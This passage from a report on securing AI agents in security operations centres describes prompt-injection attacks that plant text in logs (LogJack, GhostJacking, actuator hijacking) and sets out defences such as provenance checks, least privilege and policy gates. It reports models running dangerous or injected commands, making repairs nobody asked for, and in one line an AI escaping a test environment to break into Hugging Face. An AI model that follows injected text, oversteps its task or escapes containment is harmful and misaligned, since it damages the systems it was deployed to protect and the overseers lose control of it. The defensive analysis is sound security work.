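Sonnet's 0% in the first column makes it look safer than it was. It never ran the attacker's exact command, but in about a fifth of the trials it ran a dangerous command of its own. It ran no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the injected text probably contributed. Opus ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on malicious ones, which suggests it was also too willing to make changes when nobody was attacking. Some of the harmless logs described repairs staff had already completed, to test whether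 a model would repeat them.

Detecting an injection did not always prevent damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one text as suspicious and removed an address that would have received stolen data, but then ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a live system's settings. The injection's wording also mattered. In all five trials of each, GPT-4o resisted an injection presented as a system override but followed one that cited an invented company procedure.

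Shah also told the agents to report their findings without making any repairs. Llama still ran the injected command in 30% of trials, while the rate for every other model fell below 2%. This instruction is weaker than removing the tool for running commands, because it is only more text for the model to read. Without that tool, an agent cannot run the injected command, whatever the log contains.

Filters designed to detect prompt injection missed almost every attack. Microsoft's filter caught 1 of the 32 attacks, Google's caught none, and an open-source filter from ProtectAI caught 1 but also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls. However, the filters detected the same attacks when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log entry. A buyer who tests a filter by pasting in an attack on its own could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

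Most SOC agents should be harder to exploit than these debugging agents if their tools accept only a few fixed actions. An agent whose only powerful tool isolates machines cannot install software for an attacker. But an attacker can still make it isolate the wrong machine by influencing only the machine name it passes to the tool.

### Turning a SOC's containment against its owner

Nguyen tested this danger in a 2026 study of a deployed detection and response system whose language model read logs and could change firewall rules without human approval. Nguyen calls the attack actuator hijacking, after the component that carries out actions. The attacker has no access to the SOC and only causes activity on a machine that the SOC monitors, as any intruder does.

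Nguyen divides the attacks into five categories. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Category | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Detection suppression | The agent closes an alert about stolen patient records. |
| Adversarial enforcement, or self-inflicted denial of service | The agent blocks a server that the wards need. |
| Blast-radius leverage | The agent disables one account that runs jobs on many servers. |
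| Incident-integrity manipulation | The agent names the wrong machine in the case record. |
| Context bleed | Text from one alert changes the agent's verdict on an unrelated laptop. |

The experiment used eight scenarios from four of the categories. Without a defence, the attacker hijacked the system in three of the eight scenarios. In one, the outside attacker used the SOC's containment to cause an outage by making the system block the network's own gateway, the device through which its machines reach other networks. With the full defence, no hijacked action took effect in any of the eight.

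Those results show that the attack can work on a real system, which simulations and chatbot demonstrations cannot show. They are much weaker evidence of how often it works or how reliable the defence is. Nguyen describes the work as a case study of one model in one deployment. Eight scenarios are also very few, since a defence that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 10% chance of stopping all eight (0.75⁸).

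### Checking where each value came from

Nguyen's defence restricts the arguments of a privileged action, which are the values passed in the tool call, such as the address in a request to block an address. Each argument must come from a trusted field that ordinary software has extracted from the log and labelled with its source, not from the model's free-text reasoning, which text in the logs may have influenced.

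In the attack on the prescription server, the check might work as follows:

1. The firewall records the stranger's real address from the network connection, and software labels that field as trusted.
2. The web server records the text of the stranger's request, and software labels that field as untrusted.
3. The agent asks to block the prescription server's address.
4. The check finds that address only in the untrusted text and refuses the request.

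A request to block the stranger's own address would pass the check. The check would also stop some errors that involve no attacker, such as the mistyped address ending in 71, which appeared in no log field.

Checking only which tool the agent uses would miss this kind of attack, because blocking an address is part of the agent's job. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a different defence, separates attacks that make an agent call the wrong tool from attacks that put the attacker's value into a legitimate call. *ActGuard* (2026) gives experimental support for checking the values. It tested a system that audits actions before they run, and removing the part that locates contaminated arguments reduced performance more than removing any other part.

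The defence can fail when a trusted field contains an accurate value that is still a bad target. If an intruder attacks from a computer in the clinic behind the shared gateway, the firewall correctly records the gateway's address. A request to block that address would pass the check and cut off the whole clinic. Preventing this requires a rule about the target itself. Addington's Agent-Lock design includes such rules, including one that forbids actions that would make sign-in systems unreachable.

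The agent can also take the wrong action on a legitimate target. If a cover story persuades it to close a real alert, the check finds nothing wrong because the alert's number comes from a trusted field. The check may also block useful work. A malicious address often appears only in a phishing email or downloaded script written by an attacker. A strict check would stop the agent from blocking that address, and an analyst would have to approve the action instead.

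The labels that record where text came from also need protection. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The check failed because it trusted statements about the source inside the tool's output, where an attacker could write them. The fix was to have the surrounding software match each result to the tool call that produced it.

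Labels can also disappear when an agent condenses old cases into stored memories. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system kept a claim but lost the limits on how far to trust it. In the hospital, a stranger's note about the prescription server could become an unlabelled statement in the agent's memory and affect a case weeks later. In the tests, storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

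### GhostJacking

Tenet, a startup that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated GhostJacking against commercial products at DEF CON. According to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the agent reads the text planted in error logs when a user asks it to review and fix the logged errors.

PointGuard AI describes the result with each of three services:

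- **Cloudflare**, which filters traffic to websites, had blocked the attacker's request and logged it. An agent that reviewed the log then changed the site's DNS records, which tell browsers where to find it, to point to a destination the attacker controlled.
- **Datadog**, which monitors software, passed on an alert that the attacker had crafted. A coding agent responded by running commands that exposed passwords or keys.
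- **Sentry**, which collects error reports, held a report containing the attacker's text. The text influenced a repair written by one AI system, and a second coding agent then trusted that repair.

The Sentry attack shows how adding a second agent can give injected text more authority. The second agent received what looked like a colleague's proposed repair, with no sign that text injected by an outsider had shaped it.

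Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the setup Cloudflare recommends. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even the lower figure is far above the 0% and 8.8% that Anthropic's two models scored in LogJack. The tests used different text and tools, and Tenet's researchers could aim at one setup, while Shah used a fixed collection. A low score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a particular deployment is safe.

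The Cloudflare demonstration used Claude Code, which is not sold as a SOC agent, but it comes close to SOC work because the agent read a security log and had permission to change the systems the log described. An organisation that connects a general coding agent to its security logs may create the same risk without buying a SOC agent.

### The claim about 90 organisations

When CrowdStrike announced its annual threat report in February 2026, it wrote that attackers had exploited "legitimate GenAI tools" at more than 90 organisations during 2025. The attackers injected prompts that made the tools generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. An article that cites the report for this number is headlined *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, but CrowdStrike did not describe the tools as security tools.

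CrowdStrike's announcement does not name any of the tools or identify any of them as a SOC agent. The article also states that all of the compromised tools could read data and none could change a firewall rule, but the announcement does not include this detail. Even according to the article, nobody has yet exploited autonomous SOC agents in this way at scale.

CrowdStrike's count is still stronger evidence of criminal interest than Check Point's single malware sample, because it covers thefts from real organisations. The count does not show how often attackers failed or whether the affected tools had any protection.

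Hijacked actions are easier to look for in an organisation's own records than misled verdicts, because each action has a target. For every past containment, a reviewer can search the agent's trace for where the target first appeared. If that was in text an outsider could write, the reviewer should check whether any independent evidence supported the action. A reviewer would have found the stranger's note about the prescription server this way, but not the attack from behind the clinic's gateway, because the firewall itself recorded the address.

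## Setting the agent's permissions

In the attack on the hospital's prescription server, the firewall applied the block because the agent's account had permission to block any address. The hospital could have removed that permission long before the stranger's note arrived.

### Least privilege and excessive agency

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of least privilege for users as well as programs. A program with few privileges does less damage when something goes wrong. If someone misuses a privilege, investigators also have fewer programs to check.

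*Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces the paper's eight design principles for a university course, and two more of them apply directly to agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. If staff forget to add a laptop to the list of machines an agent may isolate, the agent's request fails and they soon notice. If they instead keep a list of machines it may not isolate and forget a server, nothing looks wrong until the agent isolates that server. "Complete mediation" means the system checks every access and updates any stored decision when someone's authority changes.

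OWASP, an organisation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, uses the term excessive agency for a weakness that lets a model's mistaken or manipulated output cause damage. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three causes, each of which could arise in a SOC:

- Excessive functionality: the agent has tools its task does not need. For example, a connector for reading machine details can also remove a machine from EDR monitoring.
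- Excessive permissions: the tool suits the task, but the account behind it reaches too far. An agent that should read only the emails employees report uses an account that can read every mailbox.
- Excessive autonomy: the agent takes a high-impact action without independent approval, such as isolating a domain controller on its own verdict.

Autonomy levels address excessive autonomy, but fixing excessive functionality and permissions requires changing the agent's tools and accounts. OWASP also recommends limiting how many actions an agent can take in a given time. This does not prevent harmful actions, but it gives staff a chance to notice the first few before many more follow.

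Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for that edition. The incidents cover language-model applications in general, so the ranking does not show how often SOC agents fail in this way.

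### A procedure for setting permissions

An organisation can set an agent's permissions in eight steps:

1. List the agent's tasks.
2. List the API calls each task needs. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests one program can make of another.)
3. Remove every other tool and permission.
4. Give reading and acting separate identities.
5. Limit changes to a named group of machines or accounts.
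6. Issue credentials for acting one incident at a time, with an expiry.
7. Keep passwords, keys and tokens out of the model's input.
8. Deny the agent any control over its own permissions, its logs and the exclusion lists that tell security tools what to ignore.

The second and third steps usually remove many permissions. Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type* lists the actions that a program can request through Defender for Endpoint, the company's EDR product. These include isolating a machine, releasing it, removing it from Defender, stopping and deleting a file, and running a series of commands on the machine. An agent whose only task is to isolate machines needs only the first. Even releasing a machine is better left to people, since an attacker could use injected text to get an infected laptop back onto the network.

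Giving the agent separate identities for investigation and containment lets staff suspend its power to act without stopping its investigations. It also makes the records clearer, because every containment action appears under an account used for nothing else. The separation achieves little if the model can use both identities without restriction, so a program outside the model should control the containment identity and allow its use only for requests that pass the program's checks.

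Expiry dates can also give less protection than they seem to. An application that connects to Defender uses a secret to obtain an access token, which Microsoft says lasts one hour. An agent that holds the secret can obtain a new token whenever the old one expires, so the organisation needs a separate program to keep the secret and give the agent a short-lived credential that names the incident and the machine.

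The model does not need to read any of these credentials, because the connector can add the token after the model produces a request such as "isolate this machine". Secrets can still reach the model by accident. With Microsoft's sample code, a developer pastes the secret into the program for a test and is then meant to move it somewhere safe. If the developer forgets to move it, an agent that can read the organisation's code can also read the secret.

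*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate (the Australian government's cyber security agency) and agencies from four other countries, gives an example of the danger in the eighth step. An organisation gives a software-update agent permission to write anywhere on its machines. An employee asks the agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying the record of what happened on the network.

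Control over identities is even more dangerous, because an agent that can change its own permissions has no fixed limits. Microsoft's *Agent ID Administrator* role is for managing the identities of AI agents. According to Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, someone with that role could also take over the identities of applications that were not agents, until Microsoft removed that power. Silverfort sells identity security, but the case is a warning that a role can grant more power than its name suggests.

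Staff need to repeat the procedure when the agent's tasks or tools change. The same joint guidance describes a purchasing agent whose owner checked its permissions only at first deployment. Other agents trusted it, and an attacker who compromised one of its minor tools could approve payments. The guidance also warns against checking permissions only when a program starts, because an attacker may exploit an old decision to allow access. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation addressed the same problem half a century earlier.

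### An agent that may isolate only office laptops

Suppose the hospital wants its agent to isolate only office laptops. Defender for Endpoint runs on 2,000 of the hospital's machines: 1,200 office laptops, 650 ward computers and 150 servers, including the four that handle sign-ins. Defender has also found 300 unmanaged devices on the network, such as medical scanners, which do not run its software.

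An engineer registers one application for the agent and copies its permissions, which Microsoft calls scopes, from the instructions for other products. The read scopes come from Swimlane's *Microsoft Defender*, a set-up guide for a SOC automation product, which lists them as examples and tells readers to grant only what their playbooks need. Another scope comes from ServiceNow's *Register and configure the Microsoft Defender in the Microsoft Azure portal*, which describes a different integration. The engineer then adds the isolation scope.

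| Scope | What it allows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert.Read.All | Reading all alerts | Agent | Agent's reading identity |
| Machine.Read.All | Reading data about all machines | Agent | Agent's reading identity |
| File.Read.All, Ip.Read.All, Url.Read.All | Looking up files, internet addresses and web addresses | Agent | Agent's reading identity |
| Ti.ReadWrite.All | Reading and changing Defender's list of indicators | Agent | Nobody |
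| Machine.Isolate | Isolating machines | Agent | Policy gate |
| **Machines and devices the agent can cut off** | | **2,300** | **1,200, and no more than three an hour** |

The agent never needed Ti.ReadWrite.All. With that scope, a misled agent could have changed the indicators that Defender uses to recognise attacks.

The figure of 2,300 includes the unmanaged devices because the same API call can cut them off from the network, according to Microsoft's *Isolate machine*. Microsoft limits the call to 100 requests a minute and 1,500 an hour. Within those limits, the agent could isolate 1,500 machines in 15 minutes and all 2,300 machines and devices in just over an hour.

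With the new settings, the agent can have one laptop isolated per incident it investigates, up to the hospital's autonomy matrix limit of three an hour. At the earlier invented cost of $200 per wrongly isolated laptop, the worst hour would cost $600. Wrongly isolating a single domain controller would have cost $500,000. The new permissions reduce the damage from an error but don't make errors less likely, since an attacker could still get the agent to isolate the wrong laptop.

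### Where Defender's scopes are too coarse

The hospital cannot reduce the number of machines the agent can isolate from 2,300 to 1,200 by choosing a narrower scope, because Machine.Isolate applies to both laptops and servers. Defender lets an administrator sort machines into device groups and limit a role to particular groups, but whether those limits apply to an agent depends on how it signs in.

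An agent can use Defender through a user account or as an application without a user, which Microsoft recommends for programs that run in the background. According to the instructions for isolating a machine, a user account needs access to that machine's device group. The instructions list no such requirement for an application, so the hospital should assume that an application with Machine.Isolate can isolate every machine, unless a test proves otherwise.

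The hospital could create a user account for the agent, with a role that covers only the office laptops. Defender itself would then enforce that restriction. But a program that runs all night would have to sign in as a user, and the hospital would have to protect the account's password. The role also would not enforce the limit of three isolations an hour.

The alternative, which the table assumes, is to give the Machine.Isolate permission to a policy gate. The agent sends the gate the machine's permanent identifier and the incident number. The gate looks up the machine in Microsoft Defender, which records its device group and any tags staff have added. If the group is "Office laptops" and the machine belongs to that incident, the gate sends the isolation request. It refuses requests to isolate unmanaged devices or machines without a group, and any request to release a machine.

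This makes the device groups and tags part of the agent's permissions. If the agent could edit them, it could label a server as an office laptop and then isolate it. A person could cause the same problem by putting a new server in the wrong group, so the hospital also needs to check the groups regularly.

Some laptops may have to stay outside the group. Microsoft warns that an isolated machine cannot reach Defender's cloud service if all its traffic normally passes through a VPN, an encrypted connection to the organisation's network. Staff might then be unable to release the laptop remotely. Microsoft recommends letting Defender's traffic bypass the VPN, and the hospital should make that change before allowing the agent to isolate laptops used at home.

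### Why read access is also risky

An agent with read-only access cannot isolate the wrong machine, but it can leak what it reads, and security logs often contain secrets. An employee may type a password into the user-name field by mistake, or an administrator may include one in a command. Some logged web addresses contain a code that lets anyone who has it use another person's session.

OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a person's email through a connector that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email containing injected text that makes the assistant search the mailbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Any of three changes would prevent this: a connector that cannot send, an account with read-only permission, or a requirement that the user press "send".

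UnderDefense's *AI SOC Guardrails in 2026* (2026) calls the combination of reading outside data, reading internal data and sending data out the "Lethal Trifecta". UnderDefense, which sells a SOC agent, considers the combination hard to avoid because agents are useful for reading outside data and acting on it. The first two parts are especially hard for a SOC agent to avoid, since its job is to compare what outsiders send with what happens on internal systems. The hospital therefore has most to gain from restricting how data leaves.

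An agent can leak data in ways that are not always obvious. Many agents look up suspicious domain names on outside services, and the name itself can carry data. Injected text might cause an agent to look up a name under the attacker's domain that contains a password from the logs. The attacker would then find the password in the domain's record of lookups. Data can also leak through a ticket that a supplier can read, or through a link in a chat message that another program opens automatically.

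The hospital could let the agent's software contact only a short list of addresses, and keep a local copy of the list of malicious domains so that most lookups stay inside its network. It could also mask passwords in logs before the model reads them. Analysts would still need access to the originals, because an intruder's use of a particular stolen password may matter to the investigation.

Scopes do little to limit what the agent can read. Raynet's *API Permissions* lists Machine.Read.All as the minimum permission its product needs, and says the product will extract data about every machine in Defender. A hospital that wanted its agent to read data only about office laptops would again need software between the agent and Defender to filter the results.

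### Providers with many customers

A managed security provider may run one agent for dozens of organisations. In Microsoft's cloud, each organisation has its own tenant, which keeps its users, machines and data separate. A provider can register one application for use in many tenants, but an administrator at each customer must approve it.

To act for a customer, the provider's software sends Microsoft that customer's tenant ID with the application's ID and secret, which are the same for every customer. Anyone who stole the application's ID and secret could reach every tenant that had approved the application. If the provider had 40 customers like the hospital and the application had Machine.Isolate, the thief could cut off 92,000 machines and devices.

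Microsoft tells providers to request only the permissions their integration needs. A provider could reduce the risk further by registering one application for reading and another for isolating. A customer could then approve only the reading application, and anyone who stole that application's secret could not use it to isolate anything.

A provider that uses one agent for several customers also has to keep their data and access separate. If a single run could use every customer's credentials, text in one company's logs might lead the agent to isolate a machine at another. Ordinary software should select the customer's tenant from the source of the alert and give the agent access to that tenant only. The agent should not use memory from one customer's cases in another's, and the policy gate needs a separate list of permitted machines for each customer.

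Customers may have to look in several places to learn what a provider can do. Microsoft is bringing Defender's permissions together in one system, but that system does not support permissions for applications or partner groups in Microsoft Sentinel, the company's SIEM. Microsoft tells customers who need those permissions to keep managing Sentinel's permissions in Azure, its cloud platform. A customer that reviewed only the new system could miss the access that applications and partner groups have.

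### Official guidance

The joint guidance from six agencies advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most SOC agents, because security logs are sensitive and containment can stop important work.

The Australian Signals Directorate is more permissive in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), which suggests that AI could run several response playbooks at once during a busy period while people oversee high-impact decisions. It also calls for least privilege and limits on the data that AI systems can read. But it recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", and isolating even one laptop changes its state. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would wait for approval in cases where the decision rule favours acting at once.

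In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded with advice that fits the laptop example better. It recommends giving agents only the permissions they need for approved tasks and requiring human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. It also advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses and add privileges only as their confidence and safeguards improve. Organisations must still decide whether isolating a laptop counts as high-impact.

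Standards for agents' identities are less developed. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a discussion paper from the US standards agency, asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Until NIST or another body settles these questions, buyers who want credentials that expire with each incident will have to check whether each product supports them.

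### Current practice and the cost of tight permissions

Many organisations appear to give agents authority before setting limits on it. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on an Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they knew how their AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

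About a quarter of respondents had found an agent connecting to a system without security approval, and similar shares had found one reading data it should not have accessed or starting an unapproved action. Most agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option.

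Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits when buyers worry about excessive access. The survey covers AI agents in general. The 70% could include very minor actions, and is consistent with Bromiley's finding that only 7% of those who used AI in security called their deployment fully autonomous. The gap between 84% and 49% is more informative, because the same people answered both questions and had little reason to understate what they could audit.

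According to Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara, it is hard to know in advance what permissions a new agent will need, and nobody wants to interrupt work that the agent already does well. Organisations therefore plan to restrict it later, "but that day rarely comes".

An agent's advantage over a playbook is that it can take steps nobody planned. A serious objection to tight permissions is that a list of permitted calls rules out some of those steps. If an attack spreads from a laptop to a server at three in the morning, the hospital's agent cannot isolate the server and can only call an analyst. The attack may spread further before anyone answers.

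But most of that flexibility comes from choosing what to read. The hospital's agent keeps all its search tools, so it can investigate the server as freely as before. Ziv Karliner, who runs the agent-security company Pillar Security, similarly says in SC Media that he would let an agent decide how to do a task, but not which systems it may access or which consequential actions it may take.

Refused requests also show where the limits are too tight. If the gate records each one, the hospital can review them every month and add any permission the agent repeatedly needed for good reasons. Starting with broad permissions reveals much less, because an unused permission causes no errors and gives nobody a reason to ask about it. Nandakumara suggests that organisations already running agents start with an agent that can reach data they cannot risk losing, write down the three or four things it must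 do, and limit it to those.

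## Checking each action outside the model

The hospital agent's new permissions let it have at most three office laptops isolated per hour, but it may pick the wrong ones. A permission covers one type of action on one group of machines, but whether a particular isolation makes sense also depends on which laptop it affects, what staff are doing on that laptop, and what the agent has already cut off.

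### What a permission leaves open

Suppose the agent asks to isolate a laptop in the hospital's payroll office and has permission to do so. Isolating the laptop could still be a mistake. The malware may be on a different laptop, or IT staff may be copying the laptop's files to a replacement, which can look like theft. The agent may also have isolated the office's other two laptops earlier that hour, so that losing the third would stop the payroll run.

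Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a fuller description of an agent's authority. They borrow it from the regulation of self-driving cars, where an operational design domain (ODD) sets out the conditions in which a car may drive itself. For a SOC agent, the organisation lists the combinations it permits:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

Here A is the set of assets, T the time windows, D the sensitivity of the data involved and P the possible responses. An ordinary permission usually covers only A and P. In the researchers' example, the agent is allowed to contain some machines on its own during normal operation, but not during maintenance or a migration.

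Such a list still does not account for the agent's earlier actions. *Sapien* (2026) argues that a policy must be stateful, meaning that what an agent may do next depends on what it has already done and read. For example, a rule applied separately to each of the hospital's four sign-in servers could not have stopped the third isolation without also stopping the first.

A tool may carry out an action that the organisation's rules forbid without any sign of a problem. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes this failure in a test of airline customer-service agents, where the booking tool made forbidden changes and no error appeared in the trace. The researchers added four checks that ran before each change. These improved gpt-4o-mini's results, and almost all of the improvement came from the check on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. A SOC may likewise gain most from a few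 precise rules about its most damaging actions.

### Why the rules belong in code

An organisation could write its rules into the model's instructions. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. Two models drafted response plans from a list of five actions. Two of the actions, isolating a machine and restoring one, needed approval.

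Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed an unapproved action in 36% of its plans when its instructions omitted the rules, and in 87% when they included them. The same rules lowered GPT-5.2's rate slightly, from 54% to 47%. The rules named the restricted actions, which may have drawn Claude's attention to them, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The researchers then passed all 800 plans through an ordinary program that removed every unapproved action. It removed 466 actions, of which 431 would have restored a machine and 35 would have isolated one. They report that this did not make the plans less useful, because the plans still contained as many of the actions that the SOC's analysts had taken. But the analysts had taken none of the 466 removed actions, so removing them could not have lowered that count. The incidents also never triggered the rules about mandatory steps and the order of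 steps, so the results apply only to approval.

A policy gate applies this idea to live actions. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and deterministic code allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. The code returns the same decision for the same request and underlying records, so staff can test each rule separately. A second language model acting as judge would lack this consistency, and injected text could mislead it too.

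The gate is only as reliable as the information it uses. Canale's gate relied partly on the model's own confidence, which a cover story can raise. A gate is stronger when it uses records that neither the model nor an attacker can change.

### One request through Agent-Lock

*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, a paper by Addington from a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, describes a policy gate called Agent-Lock that treats the model as an untrusted operator. Before the model reads a log, software labels each field with its source and removes or neutralises text that resembles instructions. The gate then checks whatever the model proposes.

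Suppose the hospital uses Agent-Lock, and the agent proposes to isolate a payroll laptop that has contacted a known malicious server. The request might pass through these checks:

1. Typed action: the proposal must be a structured record that gives the type of action, the target, the evidence and a way to undo the action. This one names "isolate host", the laptop, an EDR record of the connection and the command to release the laptop.
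2. Evidence: the source must have a high enough trust score. The EDR software's score is above the hospital's threshold.
3. Asset tier: the inventory ranks each machine from tier 0, the most critical, to tier 3. The laptop is in tier 3.
4. Change ticket: the change calendar shows no planned work on the laptop.
5. Action budget: the hospital allows three isolations an hour, and the agent has used one.
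6. Reachability: a map of dependencies shows that the SOC would still be able to reach its monitoring and sign-in systems.

The gate allows the request, sends it to the EDR software and logs the decision with the version of the rules it applied. In Addington's tests, the checks added an average of 54 milliseconds.

Changing any one fact could change the outcome. The first and last verdicts below follow Agent-Lock's rules, while the other two are choices the hospital might make.

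| What is different | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The target is a sign-in server. | Block |
| IT staff are moving the laptop's files under an approved ticket. | Escalate |
| The agent has already isolated three laptops this hour. | Escalate |
| The target is the only machine that still forwards logs to the SIEM. | Block |

Agent-Lock also escalates when an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. A budget can limit harm as well as the number of actions. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) sets separate budgets for downtime, false positives and firewall changes in a simulated network. Its limits of 10 false positives and 20 firewall changes were chosen to stress the simulator, so a real SOC would need to set its own limits.

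An agent can exceed its budget if the gate counts an isolation only after the EDR software confirms it. Suppose the hospital's agent has one isolation left this hour, and two runs of the agent send requests at the same moment. Both requests could pass because neither has been counted yet. The gate should reserve an isolation in the budget before it sends the request to the EDR software.

When an agent escalates an action to a person for approval, the approval should cover only that action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage cloud software, in which each approval is tied to the exact tool and arguments and has an expiry time. If an analyst approved isolating one payroll laptop, the agent could not use that approval to isolate another. The design also hands the incident to a person after repeated refusals, or when a change does not improve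 the problem that prompted it.

### The tier-0 guarantee and its assumptions

Addington offers a proof that no action Agent-Lock executes can disrupt a tier-0 asset, provided that an attacker has altered at most one log record behind the decision. The proof rests on a single rule:

BLOCK if a ∈ A_D and target(a) ∈ Tier 0

Here a is the proposed action and A_D is the set of disruptive actions, such as isolating a machine, shutting it down or revoking a user's access. The rule does not use the logs or the model's reasons, so injected text cannot change its result. This guarantee depends on three assumptions.

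The gate's most demanding requirement is that every tier-0 asset has the correct label. If staff set up a fifth sign-in server and record it as an ordinary server, the gate will let the agent isolate it. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the inventory as tier 0, which protects a new server that nobody has recorded, but not one with the wrong label.

Labels can also be out of date. Agent-Lock copies the inventory once an hour and caches each machine's tier locally for up to 60 minutes. If the two delays add up, a correction could take almost two hours to reach the gate. Addington's sample request identifies its target by IP address. If the network has reassigned that address since the last copy, the gate may check the tier of one machine and isolate another.

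The second assumption is that each tool has only the effects the gate is designed to check. Suppose two of the hospital's sign-in servers are virtual machines running on one physical server that the inventory lists as tier 2. Isolating the physical server could cut off both sign-in servers, even though the request didn't name a tier-0 asset. The reachability check might catch this, but only if the dependency map shows that the sign-in servers run on that physical server.

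The third assumption is that the attacker alters at most one log record per decision and cannot change the gate's code or the asset list. The one-record limit seems unnecessary for this guarantee, since the rule gives the same result however many records the attacker alters. But the guarantee does depend on protecting the asset list, because an intruder who could edit the list could move a domain controller to tier 3 and then trick the agent into isolating the controller.

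The code must also match the proof. Addington's sample rule for tier-0 assets covers shutting down and isolating machines, but not revoking users' access, which the guarantee also covers. A buyer should therefore try every type of action against a tier-0 target. The paper describes Agent-Lock as refusing by default, but the sample rules allow any action they do not cover, so the surrounding code would have to refuse those actions.

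The evidence check in the sample code has another weakness, because the gate reads the source's name from a field that the model fills in. A misled model could name the EDR software as the source of a claim it read in a stranger's web request. The gate should retrieve the cited record and confirm that it supports the requested action, much as Nguyen's defence confirms the source of each argument.

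### What Addington's test measured

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic cases, running each five times. He took network traffic from a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices and wrapped it in artificial alerts. Twenty cases were real threats, 15 were unusual but harmless, 10 contained injected text, and five contained false logs that implicated the organisation's own systems. The agent ran on GPT-4, which was an old model by 2026.

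| | No gate | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out on real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations in harmless cases | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations in cases with injected text or false logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

A violation was a destructive or incorrect action that the system carried out. The format check alone prevented few violations, because a harmful request can be correctly formatted. The full gate prevented all of them but refused 6% of the valid actions. At that rate, about 1 in 17 of the hospital's correct isolations would fail or wait for a person while the attack continued.

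The experiment measured only the checks on individual proposals. Addington has not yet measured the action budget or the reachability check, which deal with harmful sequences of actions. He also lists tests with out-of-date inventories and change tickets as future work. The zeros therefore do not cover some of the gate's most likely failures, and a test this small could easily miss occasional ones.

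Another result is hard to reconcile with the table. When Addington turned off the check on evidence sources, 8 of the 10 injections succeeded. An agent with no gate should then have failed in at least 8 of the 15 cases with injected text or false logs (53%), but the table gives 22%. The experiment supports checking where evidence comes from, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### A closed list of actions

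A gate has far more to check when an agent can write its own commands than when it chooses from a short list. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built a system whose model selects an intent from a closed list and supplies an argument, such as the address to block, but never writes a command. The intents are to block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prewritten script.

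Ordinary software then makes three checks:

1. The intent must be on the list.
2. The argument must have the right format, so a request to block an address must contain a valid address.
3. The software inserts the argument into a command template and scans the result for programs that are not permitted and for characters that could start another command.

These checks address the danger that LogJack measured, in which a model copies an attacker's command from a log and runs it. An attacker can still influence which intent and argument the model chooses. The closed list also includes deleting files, which staff may be unable to reverse, so not every action on it is safe.

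The researchers simulated three attacks, which produced 54 alerts and 41 proposed actions. A person had to approve each action, and none ran.

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated password guessing | 26 | 36 | All correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. |
| A program giving an attacker remote control | 14 | 1 | Right action, wrong target |
| Use of a stolen account | 14 | 4 | Wrong action: block an address instead of disabling the account |

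The 36 correct proposals appear to name the same attacker's address, so they are closer to one good decision repeated than to 36 separate successes.

In the wrong-target case, the model should have given the process ID of the malicious process but gave a value from another part of the alert. The researchers say their software would have rejected this value because its format was wrong. If the model had given the ID of a different running process, the format would have been correct and the software could have stopped a harmless program.

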